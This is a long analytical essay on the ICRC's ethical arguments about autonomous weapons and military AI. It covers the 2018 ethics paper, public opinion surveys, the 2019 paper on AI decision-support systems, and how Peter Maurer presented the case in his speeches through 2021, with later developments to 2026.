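The main ethical argument for autonomous weapons is that they may be more precise and reliable than people, and so kill fewer civilians. The United States submitted its own paper to the Group with the same date as the ICRC's. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists five ways in which such technology could reduce the risk to civilians:

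- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves;
- software that shows commanders where civilians are;
- better predictions of a weapon's effects;
- automated identification, selection and engagement of targets;
- robots and defensive systems that give soldiers time to think before they shoot back.

Its best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft attacked the bridge in hundreds of sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is good evidence for precision but little evidence for autonomy, since people chose the target. The CBU-105 is a better example. It scatters small munitions that detect and attack individual tanks, whereas an older cluster bomb spreads its explosives over the whole area. Letting the weapon find its targets may well be safer for civilians than using the older bomb.

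The ICRC replied that precision depends on a weapon's design and on how people use it. Governments had also promised that armed drones would be precise, but a precise strike based on wrong information still kills the wrong person. The ICRC added that claims of reduced risk were contentious without supporting evidence and depended on context, whereas a loss of dignity was a concern in every context. It also rejected the protection of an army's own soldiers as a justification for autonomous weapons, because remote-controlled weapons protect them too, though it allowed a possible exception for missile defence.

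This is a fair reply to a general promise, but it does not address what should happen if there were good evidence that a particular weapon spared many civilians in a particular setting. In August, a writer on the ICRC (2018) blog asked whether the law aims at the best possible protection for victims of war, or only the best "humanly possible". The American research organisation CNA (2018) recommended that the CCW talks shift their focus from processes such as human control to outcomes, above all how to reduce mistaken attacks.

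Three years later the ICRC (2021) gave a firmer answer. It argued that humans use the weapons in both cases, so one should compare people who have chosen their targets with people who have not, rather than humans with machines. The second group knows less about whom it will hit. This makes the argument considerably stronger, but the CBU-105 shows that the answer also depends on which weapon the army would have used instead.

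### What the public thought

The ICRC cited several opinion surveys as a possible sign of the public conscience. In 2011 AJung Moon, who later attended the round table, and two colleagues found that 81 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 10 per cent supported them. For remote-controlled drones, 53 per cent were opposed and 35 per cent in favour, so a large part of the opposition was to autonomy and not to robots in general. Respondents gave three main reasons: people should remain responsible, the technology might endanger civilians, and humans should always make life-or-death decisions.

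The Open Roboethics Initiative questioned 1,000 people from 49 countries in 2015. Of these, 67 per cent wanted a ban on all types of autonomous weapon, and 85 per cent opposed their use for offensive purposes. Sixty per cent said they would rather be attacked by a remote-controlled weapon than by an autonomous one. An Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries in 2017 found 56 per cent against autonomous weapons and 24 per cent in favour. Opposition was highest in Russia, at 69 per cent, and lowest in India (31 per cent), China (36 per cent) and the United States (45 per cent).

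Another survey from 2017 bears more directly on dignity. Ilse Verdiesen, also a participant in the round table, compared the American public with military and civilian staff of the Dutch defence ministry. Even when autonomous weapons and human-operated drones produced the same consequences, one of the respondents' main objections to the autonomous weapons was a lack of respect for human dignity. The Dutch staff were about as worried about dignity as the American public. However, they rated the two kinds of weapon as equally "fair", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they saw autonomy itself as morally wrong.

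The ICRC cautioned that public opinion is not the same as public conscience, that polls cannot settle ethical questions, and that respondents may understand "autonomous weapon" differently. One may imagine a humanoid robot hunting soldiers, another a gun shooting down missiles. The surveys show widespread unease, but they are weak evidence for a universal dictate of conscience because opposition was below half in three of the countries with the largest armies.

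### "Perhaps precluding"

The ICRC concluded that its concerns about agency, dignity and responsibility were most acute for weapons that target people directly. It wrote that together these concerns could go as far as "perhaps precluding" the development and use of such weapons. The concerns might also limit anti-materiel systems, depending on the danger to human life.

The ICRC did not call for a pre-emptive ban in its 2018 ethical case, though Human Rights Watch counted 26 states that supported one by July of that year. The ICRC said that ethics does not necessarily rule out autonomy in weapons, and it asked for much the same practical elements of control as it had on legal grounds. Still, its ethical argument went further than its legal one, because it suggested that some weapons might be unacceptable however well they worked.

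However, the argument does not fully support the distinction between people and objects, because armoured vehicles usually have crews. In the ICRC's example, a weapon that strikes any matching vehicle counts as anti-materiel, yet it kills people whom nobody chose to attack. If agency is what matters, that weapon seems almost as objectionable as one that looks for soldiers on foot. The ICRC acknowledged this difficulty in its reservation about anti-materiel systems, and its 2020 joint report with SIPRI noted that the same concerns could arise over occupied aircraft, vehicles and buildings.

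### From weapons to artificial intelligence

On 6 June 2019 the ICRC extended the argument beyond weapons in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, which begins by saying that the organisation is "not opposed to new technologies of warfare per se". Some, such as those that make attacks more precise, may help protect civilians. But states choose the military uses of a technology, and the ICRC denied that these uses are inevitable.

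The ICRC was interested in three uses of AI by armies and armed groups. The first was to control robotic systems, including autonomous weapons. It noted, however, that existing weapons such as air defences mostly run on simple rules, and that many military robots use AI only to navigate or observe.

The second was cyber and information warfare. Software might search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks by itself, or counter-attack while defending against an attack. The ICRC thought that some of these programs might count as "digital autonomous weapons" and raise similar questions about human control. AI also makes it easier to fake text, audio, photographs and video, and false information in a war can lead to civilians being arrested, ill-treated or attacked.

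The third use was in decision-making, which the ICRC considered perhaps the most far-reaching. Decision-support systems analyse large amounts of data and advise people on whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, or even on the use of nuclear weapons. They can predict what a person will do from their messages, social media, face and movements. The ICRC called this an "increasing personalization of warfare".

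Its general principle was to preserve "human control over tasks and human judgement in decisions" where the consequences for people's lives are serious. Control suits a machine that acts, such as a drone that searches an area, because people must be able to direct and stop it. Judgement suits software that only makes recommendations, because an officer may have complete control over such a program, and be able to switch it off at any time, without judging its advice.

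Judgement takes time, so the ICRC suggested that these systems may need to inform decisions at "human speed" instead of accelerating them to "machine speed". This is a lot to ask, because speed is one of the main reasons armies want the software. An army that slows down while its enemy does not may lose that advantage, so states would find such a limit much easier to keep if they agreed on it together.

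The ICRC also warned that a human presence is not enough, because too much trust in a system can weaken human judgement as well as the supervision of weapons. The version of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* printed in the ICRC's journal, with updates from 2020, emphasised this more. In 2019 the ICRC had written that a program's analyses might lead to worse decisions and violations of the law. The revision attributed these to "over-reliance" on the analyses and added that using AI in weapons required "great caution".

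The ICRC uses AI itself. By 2019 it had built dashboards that analyse large volumes of data to help predict humanitarian needs, and it was exploring facial recognition to find missing people and image analysis to map populations from satellite pictures. It recognised that these tools carry risks for privacy and data protection, and that people must remain involved in decisions with significant consequences. An army might use some of the same techniques to find targets, so a rule against the techniques themselves would make little sense.

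### Does the argument apply to software that only advises?

In one respect, the ICRC's ethical case against autonomous weapons does not apply to software that only identifies targets. Suppose a program examines drone footage and marks a hundred vehicles as probable rocket launchers, and an officer looks at one of them and orders a strike. The officer has chosen the specific target, place and time, which is the choice the ICRC found missing in autonomous weapons, and can also hold fire. Software of this kind falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon unless it starts the attack itself.

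But suppose the officer has twenty seconds for each vehicle and sees only a score. The officer still orders the strike, but the only reason anyone could give for it is that the program rated the vehicle highly. As with the signature, this explains the strike without justifying it. The ICRC had anticipated this problem in 2018, when it briefly mentioned "decision aids" and warned that relying on them too much would make the human decision less meaningful. The argument from responsibility therefore applies quite well here, and the argument from agency applies to the extent that the officer's approval has become a formality.

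Commanders have always acted on reports they could not check, and human analysts may also be wrong, biased or in a hurry, but a commander can ask an analyst how they know. This is often impossible with machine learning. The ICRC also cited researchers who tricked an image classifier into labelling a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. A person would notice the error at once from the picture but not from the label alone, so catching such errors depends heavily on what the software shows its user.

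The purpose of the advice also matters. The United States argued that AI could search hours of video and alert commanders to civilians or hospitals they would otherwise miss. Software that gives a reason not to attack seems much less troubling than software that recommends people to kill. But a commander who relies on such alerts may take the absence of one as proof that a building is empty.

Detention differs because nobody has to decide within seconds how long to hold a prisoner. An army therefore loses little by deciding at human speed, and an official can hear the prisoner's side and correct a mistake later. The ICRC compared systems used in detention decisions with the risk-assessment programs that civilian courts use for bail and sentencing, which raise similar worries about bias. It also cited Google's view that leaving judgements of criminality entirely to machines could be an affront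 to human dignity. The ethical argument applies to detention because a prisoner deserves a reason, but it supports a duty to review the program's advice more than a ban on using it.

The ICRC concluded only that its approach to autonomous weapons would be "pertinent" to decision-support systems for targeting and detention, and that specific uses might need their own rules. It did not say how much time or information a person needs before their approval counts as judgement. By 2026 the ICRC listed the integration of AI into targeting among the developments that risk eroding the limits set by humanitarian law.

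## How Peter Maurer put the case in public

The ICRC's lawyers and weapons specialists made most of its case on autonomous weapons, mainly to diplomats in Geneva. Maurer spoke to foreign ministries, generals, students and business leaders at Davos. He usually had many subjects to cover, from the war in Syria to attacks on hospitals, and autonomous weapons were seldom among the main ones. His remarks about them changed between 2012 and 2021, though less steadily than the ICRC's formal statements did.

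### From drones to "truly autonomous" weapons

Maurer gave an interview to the ICRC's journal on 10 October 2012, three months after he took office. In Bernard and Pothelet's *Interview with Peter Maurer* (2012), he mentioned robotics once, listing it with cyber warfare and drones as things that "everyone is talking about". He thought the ICRC needed a voice in that discussion. He said the ICRC might find gaps in the law, decide that the law was clear enough, or see a need to teach people how it applied, but he did not say which he expected.

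The following May he answered questions about drones in the ICRC's *The use of armed drones must comply with laws* (2013). He did not discuss autonomous weapons, but his answer about responsibility is useful for comparison. He said that drone operators may be thousands of kilometres from the battlefield, but they still run the system, identify the target and fire the missiles, so they and their chain of command are accountable, just as a helicopter pilot would be. An autonomous weapon identifies the target and fires by itself, so the same reasoning cannot be applied unchanged. That leaves the person who switched the weapon on, and experts at the ICRC's 2014 meeting could not agree on how far that person could be held responsible.

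On 19 May 2014, six days after the ICRC addressed the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, Maurer lectured on international law at the British Foreign Office. In *War, protection and the law*, Maurer (2014) described a "truly autonomous" weapon as one capable of "searching for, identifying and targeting an individual with lethal force". He said such weapons "do not yet exist", but research was advancing fast, and it was far from clear that they could ever obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. He asked whether, even if they could, the public conscience would allow machines to make life-and-death decisions. He also asked whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander would answer for a war crime.

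Most of this came from the ICRC's 2011 texts. Maurer also repeated Kellenberger's concession that someone might in theory program such weapons to behave "more ethically and cautiously" than a human, in which case the rule of precautions would arguably oblige states to use them.

That concession is hard to reconcile with the question about conscience. If the public conscience forbids machines to decide who dies, a state can hardly have a duty to use them because they kill fewer civilians. Maurer did not address this conflict. He asked states to consider the risks well before they developed such weapons, and not to use them "prematurely", while nobody could guarantee respect for the law. The word "prematurely" suggests that using them might become acceptable later. This was consistent with the ICRC's position that month, when it was asking questions and declining to join calls for a ban.

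### 2015 to 2017

No text by Maurer on autonomous weapons has turned up for 2015, the year the ICRC first called for limits. He returned to the subject in Ulaanbaatar in the spring of 2016. His *Speech given by ICRC President at National University of Mongolia* reused parts of the London lecture, sometimes word for word. He asked again how machines could be allowed to make life-and-death decisions and who would be accountable for war crimes, and he again warned about premature use. He left out the idea that a machine might be more cautious than a soldier, which is also missing from his speeches of 2018, 2019 and 2021.

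By then Maurer was saying less in public than his own organisation. In April 2016 Kathleen Lawand, the head of the ICRC's arms unit, repeated its call for limits on autonomous weapons in a keynote speech in London to campaigning roboticists and scholars, which the ICRC summarised in *Autonomous weapons systems*. Maurer told the students in Ulaanbaatar only that the weapons raised fundamental questions. He did call for action on other weapons in the same speech, encouraging Mongolia to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty and to continue towards joining the treaty on anti-personnel mines.

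In November 2017, the month the Group of Governmental Experts first met, Maurer took part in a public conversation at an international policy conference. In the published transcript (World Policy Conference, 2017), he describes a week he had just spent with the heads of technology companies on the American west coast. He spoke of the need to prepare for a possible cyberwar and did not mention autonomous weapons.

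### Davos, Moscow and Hong Kong

Hugo Slim, rather than Maurer, devoted a speech to autonomous weapons at a conference in New Delhi on 18 January 2018. Slim was the ICRC's head of policy and humanitarian diplomacy. In *Conflict, Rights and the Machine*, Slim (2018) saw "a real urgency" in the challenge.

Maurer was at the World Economic Forum in Davos a few days later, and for the occasion he wrote an article for Devex, a news site about aid and development. In *7 issues that will shape the humanitarian agenda in 2018*, Maurer (2018) mentioned "combat robots" in one sentence, between nanotechnologies and laser weapons. He wrote much more about cyberattacks, naming air traffic control, oil pipelines and nuclear plants as possible targets. The ICRC (2018) published its own list of the same seven issues, which put cyberattacks first and did not mention autonomous weapons.

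Maurer raised autonomous weapons in Davos. According to Swissinfo's *Hacking and cyber warfare are top humanitarian concerns*, they were one of two subjects that kept him up at night, and he called for international consensus on controlling them. That call was fairly close to what the ICRC was asking of states, although the wording is the reporter's.

The Devex article also contains an early hint of new law. Maurer wrote that existing rules applied to cyber warfare and other new technologies, but that "stronger, more tailor-made rules" deserved consideration. He may not have had autonomous weapons in mind, because he was talking about cyber warfare when he used the phrase again that November.

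On 4 April 2018 Maurer addressed a security conference in Moscow at the Russian government's invitation. The ICRC's ethics paper, which suggested that ethical concerns might rule out weapons aimed at people, is dated 3 April, and the Group was to meet again five days after the speech. In *Global security in a polycentric world*, Maurer (2018) reused a sentence from the Devex article about inventions that "yesterday were science fiction" and "could cause catastrophe tomorrow". He left out the nanotechnologies and changed the combat robots to "fully autonomous combat robots". He said nothing else about the robots and did not ask for human control.

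Russian officials heard one sentence about autonomous weapons in Maurer's speech, although the Group needed Russia's consent to agree on anything. Tact towards his hosts does not fully explain this, because he was quite direct about cyber operations. He said that the law prohibits cyberattacks on civilian objects and networks, and that states should check whether their cyber capabilities are lawful. He also discussed states' responsibility for the allies they arm, and the use of heavy explosives in cities. Perhaps autonomous weapons seemed remote beside these issues. Maurer may also have raised autonomous weapons in private, since the ICRC prefers confidential talks.

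Speaking at a university in Hong Kong on 22 November 2018, Maurer (2018, *New horizons in humanitarian diplomacy*) found it understandable that governments were investing in artificial intelligence and more autonomous military robots, but added that "wars have limits". He said that governments defining limits for autonomous weapons must comply with humanitarian law and respect the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

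Four of the five sentences in this passage had appeared almost word for word earlier that year in the World Economic Forum's *Algorithmic warfare is coming. Humans must retain control*, an article written in the voice of "We at the International Committee of the Red Cross". One small change suggests hurried cutting. In the article, "robotics, AI and machine learning" are changing how people analyse data and act on it. The speech replaces "robotics" with "autonomous weapons", which makes little sense because autonomous weapons do not help people analyse data.

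The overlap makes it risky to treat the Hong Kong wording as Maurer's personal view, whoever drafted the article. The London lecture had borrowed from Kellenberger in the same way. These texts are good evidence of what the ICRC was content for its president to say, but we can infer little from them about what Maurer thought or whether he pushed the organisation towards a firmer line.

The Hong Kong speech included only the mildest paragraph of the article. It left out the article's insistence that people must remain responsible for decisions to kill, that nobody can transfer their legal duties to a computer program, and that governments "must waste no time" in agreeing on limits. The article also said that agreeing to keep human control was the easy part, and that governments now had to decide how much control they needed.

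The CCW's member states were meeting in Geneva the same week, and in its news release for the meeting the ICRC quoted Maurer making a demand he had left out of his speech to the students. He said that because people now widely accepted that humans must keep control of weapons and the use of force, "we need limits on autonomy", and that it was time for states to determine how much control law and ethics required. This was his clearest public demand before 2021. He evidently had no objection to making it, but he addressed it to the governments that could act on it.

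### "Already feature in today's conflicts"

In September 2019 Maurer spoke at a United Nations event for the 70th anniversary of the Geneva Conventions, which China, South Africa and Switzerland hosted with the ICRC. In Moscow he had described combat robots as a future development, but in *Remarks by ICRC President Peter Maurer at the UN General Assembly* he said that cyber weapons, autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence "already feature in today's conflicts", and that he expected their use to grow exponentially.

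Autonomous weapons, said in 2014 to "not yet exist", had not necessarily arrived on the battlefield since then. In London Maurer had described a machine that hunts down an individual person. The ICRC's broader definition also covers guns that shoot down missiles, which navies had used for decades, so both statements can be true without any new weapon. Larson (2026) reported in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* that, as late as August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people.

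The ICRC had already started to use the broader definition in 2014, so the London lecture was out of date. The article on the World Economic Forum site had explained that existing weapons of this kind did very specific tasks in limited circumstances, such as shooting down rockets. In his 2019 remarks, Maurer left out that qualification and went straight on to ask whether we want to delegate life-and-death decisions to "software, algorithms, machines". A listener could easily have concluded that machines were already choosing which people to kill.

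In 2014 Maurer had left the question about the public conscience open. Now he offered an answer, saying that surveys regularly showed significant opposition to autonomous weapons and a strong feeling that humans must make such decisions. The ICRC's ethics paper had been more careful about how much such surveys can show.

Maurer then asked states only for an "open dialogue" with the ICRC, although its delegates in Geneva had been calling for limits for years. He was much firmer about explosive weapons. A week earlier, he and the UN Secretary-General had jointly appealed to states and warring parties to avoid using those with a wide impact area in populated places. No ICRC president made such a joint appeal about autonomous weapons until 2023, after Maurer had left.

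### The speech of 12 May 2021

No speech or article by Maurer on autonomous weapons has turned up for 2020. On 12 May 2021 he devoted a speech to them at an online briefing for diplomats. *We must decide what role we want human beings to play* began by explaining the weapons more plainly than he had before. He also said that armies already used them, restoring the qualification missing in 2019 that they did so in limited circumstances and usually far from civilians.

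To show what might go wrong elsewhere, Maurer imagined a weapon that looks for military transport vehicles. Civilian buses of a similar shape set off its sensor, and it starts to strike every bus over a wide area while its user cannot stop it. He also asked how such a weapon would spare injured soldiers if nobody was there to recognise that they could no longer fight.

He then asked states for new, legally binding rules with three parts:

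- a prohibition of unpredictable autonomous weapons;
- a prohibition of autonomous weapons used against people;
- limits on all the others, covering their targets, the duration, area and scale of their use, the situations in which armies may use them, and human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch them off.

The demand for binding rules was new. In November 2019 the ICRC had left open whether limits should be policies, standards or law. Maurer justified the change by saying that new rules would clarify how existing law restricts these weapons and add to that law where it did not address the ethical concerns. He cited the 1868 declaration against exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers as cases where states had made specific rules for a new weapon. But he also said that a political declaration or shared standards could support a treaty.

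The ICRC's proposal to ban weapons aimed at people went further than its earlier statements, though its reasons had hardly changed. In 2018 it had written that its ethical concerns might "perhaps" preclude such weapons, and in 2019 it was still asking whether they were acceptable. The proposal on unpredictable weapons was a smaller step, because the ICRC had already concluded in 2019 that a weapon unpredictable by design would be unlawful, and it now wanted this written into a treaty. The proposed limits on other weapons were mostly a reorganised version of the elements of control from 2018 and the measures in the 2020 report with SIPRI.

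Maurer did not say in the speech how unpredictable an autonomous weapon would have to be to fall under the ban. A threshold is needed because every such weapon is unpredictable to some extent. The ICRC wrote in its position paper that the user does not choose, "or even know", the specific target. Maurer also named tanks as a suitable target for the weapons that would remain legal, although the ICRC's ethical argument applies to tank crews too. Still, a treaty could workably draw the line between tanks and people, since a tank is much easier to recognise as a military target.

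Experts told Defense One (2021) that the speech would reshape the international debate, partly because governments give the ICRC a unique standing. The campaign group Article 36 argued in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* that the structure of the proposed rules mattered as well as the call for new law. That seems right, because two bans plus limits on other autonomous weapons gave governments a definite proposal to support or oppose, which the earlier calls for limits had not. In December, Maurer repeated the proposal to the CCW's review conference and asked it to start negotiations (Maurer, 2021, *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*).

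States have still not agreed to negotiate. In 2023, Maurer's successor, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for new rules by 2026. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, Spoljaric (2025) wrote that the Group's draft text was becoming "a sound basis for negotiations". She and Guterres renewed their appeal in August 2026. Larson reported that the ICRC was then still asking for the same two bans, not a ban on all autonomous weapons. At the CCW's next review conference, in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument",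 and did not settle whether it would be binding.
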